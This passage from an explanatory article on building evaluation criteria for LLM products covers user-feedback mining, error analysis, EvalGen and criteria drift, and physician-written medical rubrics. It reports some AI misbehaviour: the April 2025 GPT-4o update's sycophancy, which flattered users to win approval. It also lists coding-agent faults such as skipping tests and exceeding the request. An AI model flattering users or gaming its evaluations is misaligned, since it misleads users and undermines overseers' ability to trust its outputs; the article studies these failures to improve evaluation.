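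The criteria did not transfer well between products. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Bing criteria with ones learned from a booking chatbot's own conversations, F1 on that chatbot rose by 20.8%, and eight of the ten dissatisfaction criteria were new. Bing users were often dissatisfied with inaccurate information, whereas booking customers more often disliked having to search for themselves or accept a less preferred option. A team that borrows another product's criteria would probably miss such complaints.

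Many of the patterns these methods find are not yet constructs, because they describe the user's reaction instead of the output. The satisfaction criteria in *WildFeedback* include thanking the assistant, praising it, joking with it and following its advice. Nobody can check a reply for these reactions before the user has seen it, so the team has to go back to the conversations and find out what prompted them. The dissatisfaction criteria are closer to usable constructs, and include factual errors (18.55% of the dissatisfaction) and style (6.99%).

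Biyani and colleagues tried to derive qualities from user reactions by giving the LLM more guidance. They told it that the assistant's task was debugging C# programs, and gave it the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which concern saying enough, being truthful, staying relevant and being clear. This produced criteria such as "provides a code snippet as a solution". The LLM also generated more candidate criteria than SPUR does, and an algorithm picked those that best separated good conversations from bad.

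The data for RUBICON were 100 conversations from a month of real use, half of which were kept for testing. RUBICON's average scores for good and bad conversations differed by 27.4 points. The difference was 3.0 points for a reimplementation of SPUR trained on the same data, and 11.3 for Bing's criteria after an experienced engineer had replaced seven of the 20. RUBICON could also classify 84% of the conversations with at least 90% precision, compared with 64% for the revised Bing criteria.

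On plain accuracy, however, RUBICON and the engineer's list tied at 76%. The published percentages imply that the test set contained 25 good and 25 bad conversations, and that RUBICON accepted 11 of the bad ones and the engineer's list accepted nine. Someone who knew the product had done about as well by editing an existing list. With 50 test conversations, none of these differences is very reliable.

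The labels also came from two of the researchers, both experienced programmers, who judged whether each conversation had given concrete help. They agreed on 17 of the 20 conversations that they labelled separately. So RUBICON's criteria describe what two engineers thought would help the user, which is what the engineers at the car company had misjudged. The assistant's builders also learned from the reasons that the LLM extracted that users had no good way to give the assistant a file and sometimes mistook it for a different one. A rating of the assistant's replies would not have identified these faults.

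#### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers use SPUR as a baseline but have had to extend it. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral category because SPUR sorts every conversation into satisfied or dissatisfied. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a SPUR-style judge that must list which criteria a conversation matched before giving its verdict, so readers can trace the verdict to particular criteria.

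*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) separates the user's reaction from the system's behaviour in conversations with coding agents. LLMs proposed patterns that distinguished successful from unsuccessful conversations, and domain experts merged, split and redefined them into a final list of 24. Thirteen describe the agent's failings, such as ignoring instructions, skipping tests or doing more than the user asked. Two concern infrastructure and distinguish outside causes, such as a network fault, from failures the agent caused. The rest describe the user's follow-up, so they are available only if the user writes again after the agent has finished. A team that relied on them alone would learn nothing from users who left without comment.

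Sun and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, start without any labels from users. They give a model a positive and a negative prompt about the same conversation and compare its internal states to get a rough signal of quality. They then select the most extreme cases, and a second LLM compares the apparent best with the apparent worst and writes a scale from one to five. Operations staff add knowledge of the business, experts score 700 sessions on the scale, and a small statistical model learns to reproduce their scores. The small model's agreement with the experts was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where one is perfect agreement and zero is chance, compared with 0.73 for the company's large Qwen3-Max model acting as a judge.

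The experts' agreement was above 0.90, but they all used the same written scale, so this is evidence of reliability more than validity. One LLM chose the examples that defined good and bad, and another wrote the first draft of the definition. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may inherit the model's biases and rely on human review to catch them. The published tests compare the scores with other people's ratings, not with what the users reported. A team that wants to know what its users value could check the scale against a few hundred conversations that users have rated, and read those where its scores differ from the users' ratings.

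### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o in an A/B test seemed to like it, and its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. OpenAI normally gives a new version to a small number of users in an A/B test after automatic evaluations, safety checks and hands-on testing by experienced staff. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies and patterns of use. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds, citing four employees, that users were also more likely to return to this version daily.

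Some of the staff who tested the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But three employees cited by Khaleej Times said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

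OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the model, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

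OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust the chatbot's personality. A more detailed explanation on 2 May said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

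Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used in both the training and the A/B test, so any flattery the training encouraged could look like an improvement in the test. A larger test would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that nearly everyone shares.

Users can approve of a reply because it is correct, because it suits them or because it agrees with them, and a positive rating doesn't show which. They can also approve because the reply served a purpose that the provider doesn't share. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that the user messages leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, so some of that feedback may have come from people pleased that the model complied.

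Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI first proposed, should help detect harms that users eventually notice, such as bad advice that costs them money. It would help less when a user enjoys months of agreement and never connects a broken friendship with the chatbot that encouraged the quarrel. To detect that kind of harm, a team needs a separate construct, perhaps "disagrees when the user is mistaken", and must be willing to act on a low score even when user approval is high.

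### What only users know

Other people can judge whether an output is true, lawful or well written, but only the user knows what it was for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A chef could have fully approved the first recipe. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' Bing data, a model trained on outside raters' preferences had an F1 of 0.527 when predicting users' satisfaction, much worse than SPUR. They attribute this to the model's training, which did not draw on the people in the conversations.

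To measure what feedback adds, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked LLMs to improve 1,000 replies that users had criticized in real conversations, with and without showing them the criticism. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints with the criticism and 70% without it. A much smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. Some improvement is expected when a model has read the complaint, so the more interesting result is that a strong model failed to address 30% of complaints unaided. These figures are rough because an LLM judge made the assessments, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

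The researchers also planted errors in 2,000 replies to difficult questions, so they knew what a correction should look like. The judge's agreement with humans on this set was 0.81. The feedback came from the LLM that had planted the errors, so it was clearer than most users' feedback would be. Gemini corrected 95.6% of the errors with the feedback and 86.3% without it. For the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the researchers asked a stronger Gemini model which reply was better. It chose the corrected reply only 54.6% of the time. A team that uses a general "which is better?" judge to test its responses to user complaints could therefore discard real repairs. It would do better to have the judge check a criterion based on the complaint.

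Some complaints apply only to the user who made them and shouldn't become criteria for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an LLM decide whether each criticism would apply to all users who asked the same question, and it accepted 47.9% of them. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. This test would exclude the request for a vegan recipe, since most people who ask for pasta don't need it to be vegan. But if many users correct recipes for what they can't or won't eat, a team could use "asks about dietary restrictions when they would change the answer" as a construct for the whole product.

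## Developer observation: informal checks, error analysis and criteria drift

Developers see far more outputs than any one user does, and many start by judging them with vibe checks. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one practitioner called these checks "irreplaceable", but only three could explain with any clarity what they did during one. A developer can act on an unexplained impression, such as by returning to last week's prompt, but nobody else can apply that impression to the next thousand outputs until the developer works out what caused it.

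### From impressions to quality markers

A researcher on an educational platform tried to identify why he liked or disliked an output, which he described as trying to "dissect my vibing". Over time he collected a big list of "quality markers", which he gave to an LLM as criteria. He found numerical scores less useful than specific strong and weak passages, and he made the final judgement himself.

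Suppose a developer finds a maths story boring, then rereads it and notices that the lost fox gets home whether or not the child solves the sum. A colleague could check any story for the marker "the child's answer changes what happens next". But the marker is only the developer's guess at what bored him, so he should try it on other stories he liked and disliked. If most of the stories he liked also lack it, something else probably bored him.

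A designer on a creative writing assistant scored character dialogue in what she called a "gigantic spreadsheet". She ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud, and judged whether each one sounded like a real person and like the character she heard in her head. She gave each reply a score, out of ten as she remembered it, and used the scores to compare prompts. She said the result was still "based on vibes", although she reached it in a very structured way.

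The spreadsheet made her comparisons fairer, but it didn't give her constructs that the rest of her team could use. Each mark combined how natural a line sounded with how well it suited the character, and a line can sound natural but be wrong for a gruff sea captain. Her colleagues also don't know how she imagines the captain speaking, so she would have to describe it in writing or collect some lines that suit him and some that don't.

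Other interviewees used vibe checks to prepare for more formal evaluation. A data scientist working on law-enforcement tools first tried prompts by hand to decide what to look for. He then generated many more responses with different models and settings for users to rate. Another data scientist showed his colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and think about how to deal with them.

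*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition. This approach breaks down once many people use the product, when users complain that it feels worse after a change and the team can only guess whether it is. Anthropic at first relied on feedback from employees and outside users to improve its coding tool, Claude Code. It later added tests for narrow qualities such as concision, and then for more complex ones such as over-engineering (writing more elaborate code than the task needs).

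### Error analysis

Error analysis is a more systematic way to derive constructs from outputs. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They teach a course on the subject and wrote the book *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026). The method comes from qualitative social research and has six steps.

1. Read outputs. The developer collects traces, which are complete records of sessions with the product, from varied users and tasks. A team without users can start with artificial ones.
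2. Write an open note about anything that seems wrong, without choosing from a list of categories. Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because an early error often causes the later ones.
3. Group the notes that describe the same kind of failure.
4. Count the notes in each group.
5. Define each group precisely enough for someone else to decide whether a new output belongs in it.
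6. Read more traces and revise the groups until new traces neither add a type of failure nor change an existing one.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces. A person should read the first 30 without help, because early suggestions from an AI agent can bias what they notice. After that, the agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

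#### Ten notes and their groups

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) illustrates the same method with an assistant for people looking for an apartment. The first four notes below come from that guide, slightly reworded, and the other six are invented. Suppose a developer wrote all ten while reading 40 conversations.

| | Note | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggested a tour time that wasn't available | Impossible times |
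| 2 | Listed the amenities in a single block of text | Hard to read |
| 3 | Rescheduled a tour without cancelling the old one | Calendar wrong |
| 4 | Gave a broken link to the floor plan | Broken link |
| 5 | Offered a Sunday tour, but the office is closed on Sundays | Impossible times |
| 6 | Said pets are welcome, but the building allows only cats | Wrong terms |
| 7 | Said the tour was booked, but the calendar is empty | Calendar wrong |
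| 8 | Quoted last year's deposit | Wrong terms |
| 9 | Gave the rent but left out the compulsory parking fee | Wrong terms |
| 10 | Answered "Is there a lift?" in four paragraphs | Hard to read |

"Wrong terms" has three notes, "broken link" has one and the other groups have two each. The developer now tries to define the largest group as "every statement about costs and rules matches the current lease documents". Note 9 doesn't fit, because the rent was correct but a compulsory fee was missing. It needs its own construct, such as "mentions every compulsory cost when giving the rent". Without the written definition, the developer might have built a check for false statements and assumed that it covered missing fees.

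OpenAI groups notes 1 and 3 as scheduling problems, and notes 2 and 4 as formatting errors. These categories show which parts of the product cause trouble, but they are too broad to serve as constructs. A developer can check note 1 by comparing the suggested time with the available times, but has to look at the calendar after the conversation to check note 3. A formatting test would pass a neatly presented link that doesn't work. Grouping the notes by what a correct reply would have done avoids both problems.

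#### What the counts can show

OpenAI suggests starting with about 50 failing traces. In its example, a team might find that 35% of failures concern tour scheduling and 10% concern formatting, and so decide to work on scheduling first. But these percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often users encounter each problem. Such a sample also includes only failures that somebody has already recognized.

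Husain and Shankar's pool of varied traces avoids the second problem. But once an agent starts searching the pool for likely failures, the reviewed traces will contain a higher share of failures than ordinary use does. A team that wants to know how common a fault is should count it in a separate random sample. The team also has to judge severity for itself, since one wrong deposit can do more harm than five blocks of text.

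Reading traces until no new kinds of failure appear finds common failures more reliably than rare ones. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 74% chance of being absent from 30 random traces (0.99³⁰) and a 37% chance of being absent from 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰).

None of these guides tests whether teams that use error analysis end up with better constructs than teams that don't. They also aren't fully independent, because OpenAI credits its diagram of the process to Shankar and Husain's course materials. Anthropic similarly advises beginning with the checks developers already make by hand and 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures.

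#### Whether to write criteria first

The guides differ on when to write criteria. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. Anthropic recommends writing tests early, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the product should handle unusual cases.

The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because only some constructs are obvious in advance. The leasing company knows before it sees any output that the assistant shouldn't offer tours when the office is closed, but it is less likely to foresee that the assistant will quote the correct rent and omit the parking fee.

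A criterion that looks settled can still fail when a model produces an unexpected output. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic considers the model's answer better for the user than the expected one, though an airline might disagree. Either way, the people who wrote the test hadn't considered that solution.

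### SPADE, EvalGen and how to check the checks

A developer who adds "don't include any links" to a prompt has probably just seen a reply with unwanted links. The history of a prompt's revisions is therefore a partial record of what its developer noticed. The SPADE system uses that history to generate criteria and small Python programs that check outputs against them, with no further input from the developer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) adapts SPADE's algorithm for EvalGen, a tool that does take further input from the developer.

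EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria based on the prompt, and the developer edits, deletes or adds to them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check whose results best match those grades.

Two figures measure how well a set of checks matches the developer's judgments. An output is flagged if it fails at least one check.

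Coverage = bad outputs flagged ÷ all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs flagged ÷ all good outputs

Suppose a developer grades 100 outputs and finds 20 bad and 80 good. The checks flag 15 of the bad ones and eight of the good ones. Coverage is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, and the false failure rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. About a third of the flagged outputs (eight of 23) are good, a much larger share than the 10% rate might suggest. OpenAI's guide calls coverage the "true positive rate", and its "true negative rate" is 100% minus the false failure rate, so 90% here.

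EvalGen combines the two figures into a single alignment score, much as F1 combines precision and recall:

Alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

In the example this gives 0.82. Because a single failed check flags an output, adding a check can raise both coverage and the false failure rate but can never lower either. A team that keeps adding criteria will catch more bad outputs but may also reject more good ones.

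Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two sets of outputs they had graded themselves. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, both with a false failure rate of 39%. One of SPADE's checks looked for negative phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge to decide whether the whole description was positive. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, both systems caught 33% of the bad outputs with a 10% false failure rate, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

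The comparison suggests that letting people choose the criteria can remove checks nobody wants. But the research team supplied both EvalGen's criteria and the grades that determined the scores, which probably favoured EvalGen. Neither system was good enough to run unsupervised, because both missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries and rejected about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

### Criteria drift

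Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners, all with experience of building LLM products, use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The practitioners had to develop checks for an LLM's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the LLM had to pick out up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. One participant switched the task to judging the tweets' sentiment.

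The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. It took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two participants, for example, had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns ("Nike" but not "shoes"). At first they marked an output as bad if even one item wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

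The rule against hashtags also turned out to be ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the LLM to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to include Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the symbol. That check matched the second participant's grades, but more grading could not have fixed it for the first, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading of what that participant wanted.

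At the end, participants rated how much they agreed that the checks aligned with their grades, on a scale of 1 to 7. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

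Drift also affects coverage and the false failure rate, because both depend on the grades. Suppose the developer with 20 bad outputs relaxes the proper-noun rule, and five outputs that the checks had flagged now count as good. Coverage falls from 75% to 67% (10 ÷ 15) and the false failure rate rises from 10% to 15% (13 ÷ 85), although the checks have not changed. Developers therefore need to regrade earlier outputs whenever they change a criterion. Husain describes a tool that helps by searching earlier records for each new type of failure a person identifies.

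### Do criteria settle?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people, most of whom were working on a task they had just been given. Developers who have worked on a product for a year may be surprised less often. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because the participants were responding to particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different ones. The researchers compare criteria drift to the way teachers revise a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes.

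In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), six people who write regularly each created a rubric, had an LLM apply it to a text, and could then revise the rubric. They did this for an advertisement and then for a kind of writing they chose, such as science fiction or technical documentation. They averaged 1.9 rounds of revision after the first attempt, so criteria can also change on tasks that people choose. However, the researchers designed the interface to encourage revision, and this part of the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often people would revise without that encouragement.

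One participant found that the LLM was correcting grammar under "organization", and narrowed the criterion to structure. This participant may have had the same idea of organization throughout and learned only that the written definition didn't convey it. Teams should distinguish this from the proper-noun case, in which people changed what they were willing to accept. Revising criteria while grading was also tiring. Another participant said that judging the rubric and the essay at once felt like "my brain was splitting in two".

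In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners use an LLM to score records such as essays, job applications and descriptions of patients. These participants, too, discovered criteria gradually as they looked at the results, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built Attune, which generates criteria before the user has graded anything. An LLM compares pairs of records and gives reasons for preferring one, and Attune merges the reasons into criteria.

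Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune, and their criteria seemed much more stable. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted one to three, mostly near the start, and they rarely returned to the list afterward. For instance, an emergency surgeon added the patient's age because blood loss is more dangerous for children.

This may mean that a list drawn from many records prevents some of the surprises that cause drift. But the experts kept adjusting how the criteria determined the scores, so their standards were still changing even when the list stayed the same. Several also wanted to reword definitions, which Attune didn't let them do directly, and some deleted criteria and added them again with new wording. The sessions lasted only an hour, and the experts may have accepted a plausible list that they wouldn't have written themselves.

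Some experts became more confident in the list when a criterion they added applied to none of the records. That is weak evidence that the list was complete. If a teacher adds "answers an objection" and no essay does so, the criterion may describe what the whole class needs to learn. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that the records exhibit.

### What developers miss

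Developers can only write notes about failures they recognize. Suppose the leasing assistant asks a renter how many children she has before recommending a building. A developer might find the question friendly, while a housing lawyer would see a risk of unlawful discrimination. Reading another 100 traces wouldn't help, because the developer would miss the same problem each time. This is one reason Husain and Shankar want a domain expert to write the notes.

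Before launch, developers also depend on inputs they can imagine. OpenAI warns that simply asking an LLM for test cases tends to produce similar ones, and recommends combining several characteristics to get more variety. For the leasing assistant, it lists three channels (voice, chat and text), three purposes and two kinds of user, which make 18 combinations. Somebody still has to think of the characteristics, though. None of the 18 combinations specifies the user's language or whether they have a disability, so the tests could easily omit a renter who asks in Spanish whether a wheelchair fits through the bathroom door.

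Finally, developers may fit their standards to what the system already does. Anthropic warns that teams that put off writing tests end up inferring their success criteria from a live system. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have been learning or overfitting, and we can't tell which from their grades alone. Before relaxing a criterion, a developer can look for a reason that would still apply if the system performed better. One such reason could be that people who read these lists can easily ignore one ordinary word, provided those readers agree. The fact that outputs often break the rule wouldn't qualify.

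## Domain experts: turning professional judgement into criteria

A housing lawyer would object to the leasing assistant's question about children, but the team still has to turn her objection into a criterion that a colleague or an LLM judge can apply. Much of what professionals know is tacit, meaning they apply it without putting it into words, so what a team learns from them depends heavily on how it asks.

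Suppose a team building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines asks a pharmacist what makes a good answer. She says it should be safe and clear, and should send people to a doctor when necessary. These criteria are reasonable but too vague for scoring replies. The team then describes a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants something for a headache. The pharmacist immediately says that the chatbot must not suggest ibuprofen, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and that it should ask about other medicines before recommending any painkiller. She already knew both rules, but the general question didn't bring them to mind.

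Real outputs can also prompt such knowledge, as they did for the developers who used EvalGen. A team that holds only one early interview may never hear about tone. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who evaluate models for a living and found that they tended to start with objective qualities such as accuracy and consider style later.

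### Writing criteria for specific cases

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies the warfarin approach on a large scale. According to a comparison by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of which came from a model. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion describes something that the next reply should or should not do, and carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for a reply is

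Score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

The weights let physicians express what matters most, but they also let a reply's good features offset dangerous ones. Suppose the pharmacist gives six points for suggesting paracetamol, six for asking how long the headache has lasted, eight for explaining when a headache needs a doctor, and −10 for offering aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding. A reply that does all four things scores (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.5. A reply that only suggests paracetamol scores 0.3, although it is safer. A team that uses such weights probably also needs a rule that a reply with certain errors fails outright.

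Most HealthBench criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many, covering skills such as referring emergencies, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. In that study, 85% of the criteria were specific to a conversation and 15% were consensus criteria.

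Zheng and colleagues built a similar resource for Chinese medicine, in which 141 physicians wrote 2,500 cases, each with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. In a pilot, most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria; shorter lists missed core content and longer ones included minor details. The physicians could consult a bank of 73 general criteria, such as whether the reply explains its reasoning to a lay reader, but they tailored each list to its case. Averaged over 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the general criteria about communication, disclaimers and safety rules but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case, so a team that used only the general list would have greatly overestimated its model.

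Such criteria can set a higher standard than professionals themselves meet. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, a separate group of physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. This may simply be because busy doctors write less than a chatbot does. But a product team should know whether its criteria describe competent practice or an ideal answer, because that changes what a score means.

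#### Criticisms of physician-written rubrics

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) partly addresses this objection for HealthBench Professional, a successor built on clinicians' real chats. It compared the 985 clinical criteria with treatment guidelines, using an LLM for most of the matching, with manual checks. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. The content of these criteria therefore mostly has a good basis, but the comparison doesn't validate their weights, because a guideline can support a criterion without indicating whether it deserves five points or eight.

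Omissions from a rubric are harder to fix. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM inserted one medical error into an otherwise unchanged reply, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the faulty reply often scored the same as the original on the rubrics of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score.

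A physician writes criteria for the errors she expects. A reply that recommends paracetamol at the wrong dose, for example, still meets the criterion "Recommends paracetamol". Farrow and colleagues found that adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but someone had to name those types in advance. Checking replies against retrieved medical documents caught some of the remaining errors, but also flagged the original replies. Experts, like developers, therefore need to read real outputs as well as write criteria.

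### Editing a draft

Correcting a draft list of criteria is much less work than writing one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) had specialists correct drafts to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and their criteria, then drafted changes to both, citing Japanese sources. For each criterion, a specialist could keep the plain translation, accept the draft, rewrite it or delete it. The specialists accepted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

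The adaptation mattered most where medical advice depends on local institutions. One case, about a patient with chest pain, came from a Brazilian conversation, and its translated rubric awarded nine points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies earned those points, but 48 of the same replies earned them after the criterion was changed to require 119, the Japanese emergency number.

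Specialists also made changes that the drafts didn't contain, such as splitting a criterion that combined two requirements, removing duplicates and adjusting weights. Hisada and colleagues take these changes as evidence that such work needs human judgement, but it fell to specialists partly because the prompt had forbidden GPT-5.5 to split, merge or delete criteria or to change points. The mistakes that went unnoticed until a later review are better evidence. In one, the draft named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. The criterion seemed adapted to Japan, and only someone who knew the country's health system would have noticed the error.

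Anyone who edits a draft may accept what is already there. The Japanese physicians seem to have questioned theirs, since more than a third of the problems that they and the researchers corrected came from HealthBench itself. One original criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medicine, apparently because several physicians had contributed without reconciling their work. It is harder to know what the editors failed to add. A team can reduce the risk of omissions by asking experts to list their own concerns before they see the draft.

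### Learning criteria from comments

Many experts already write down their judgements when they comment on drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM can recover the criteria behind such comments. Its method has four steps.

1. An LLM reads comments that experts attached to particular passages and writes a rubric. Each criterion includes when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from similar criteria, and some examples.
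2. The LLM uses the rubric to write its own comments on the passages, and records which criteria it used.
3. An LLM judge compares each comment with the expert's and scores from zero to ten how well it captures the same concern at the same level of detail.
4. The LLM revises the rubric where the comments differ. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that works best on a separate set of comments.

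The rubric for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine. One of the new criteria addresses literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, a fault that a supervisor might well object to regularly without ever having written a rule about it.

Across nine tasks, the average score on new documents was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 after revision. But only two tasks, reviewing research proposals and reviewing essays by language learners, used comments that people wrote during real reviews. For the other seven, an LLM wrote the comments from existing rubrics. The final rubric raised the average score by about 2.4 points on those seven tasks, but by only 0.6 on the two with human comments. On the research proposals, the gain of 0.42 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric.

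This difference is not surprising, because when comments are written from a rubric, there is a rubric to recover. A real reviewer may not follow a stable set of rules, or may mention a fault in one draft and let it pass in the next because she is tired. The researchers also told the LLM which passages the expert had commented on, so the test doesn't show whether a learned rubric can distinguish faulty passages from acceptable ones, as an evaluation must. For now, the method looks like a good way to draft criteria for an expert to correct, but not to replace the expert.

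### Delphi rounds

When experts disagree about which criteria to adopt, the most senior or talkative one can easily decide the matter in a meeting. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by having panel members rate a list of items anonymously. The organizers send back a summary of the ratings and comments, and the members rate the items again, which lets them change their minds without embarrassment. *Do’s and Don’ts in Mealtime Management for People with Oropharyngeal Dysphagia*, a Delphi study on swallowing disorders, notes that two or three rounds are typical, because in longer studies more people drop out and those who remain may feel pushed to agree. Organizers should also decide in advance what will count as consensus. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* cites a review of 100 Delphi studies in which the median threshold was 75% agreement.

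Gu and Wang (2026), in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, ran two rounds with 20 experts between February and June 2025. Half of the panel came from hospitals' quality-control departments, and the rest from universities and health commissions. They started with 26 indicators, which Gu and Wang had drawn from earlier studies and discussions with four other experts, and rated the importance of each from one to ten. An indicator passed if it met three conditions:

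- its mean score was at least 7
- more than 20% of the panel gave it full marks
- the standard deviation was less than a quarter of the mean.

The first round eliminated five indicators. The panel merged eight others into four in an online meeting between the rounds, and 17 remained after the second round. The meeting removed some of the protection that anonymity provides.

The rule showed that the panel considered each of the 17 important, but it did not show that members agreed about which mattered most. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from zero (no agreement) to one (identical rankings), rose only from 0.263 to 0.339. Gu and Wang consider this acceptable because it is statistically significant, but significance shows only that the agreement was better than chance.

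The panel then compared indicators in pairs to produce weights. Having a kind name, image and voice received a weight of 0.060, more than protecting the user's privacy, at 0.051. The panel probably didn't choose this order deliberately. Each category's weight is divided among its indicators, and the category containing privacy had four indicators while the other had three. A team that derives weights this way should read the whole final list and ask whether anyone would defend the order.

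A rating can also mislead a team about how to use a criterion. Valdivia and Burelli (2025), in *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, asked ten people who design game stories or generate them with LLMs to rate 23 qualities from one to five. The absence of toxic content had a median rating of only 3.0, among the lowest. Yet it was also classed as a "must-have", a quality that players don't praise when it is present but are annoyed to find missing. A team that kept only the ten highest-rated qualities would have dropped it. The study has so far reported only one round, which eliminated nothing, so it shows what the experts thought individually but not whether they would come to agree. Their comments revealed two qualities missing from the list, a distinctive narrative voice and a story that suits its genre.

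### Measuring agreement between experts

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which two people give the same verdict. It can be high merely because both say yes to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is one when two people always agree and zero when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two pairs of experts each make 100 decisions.

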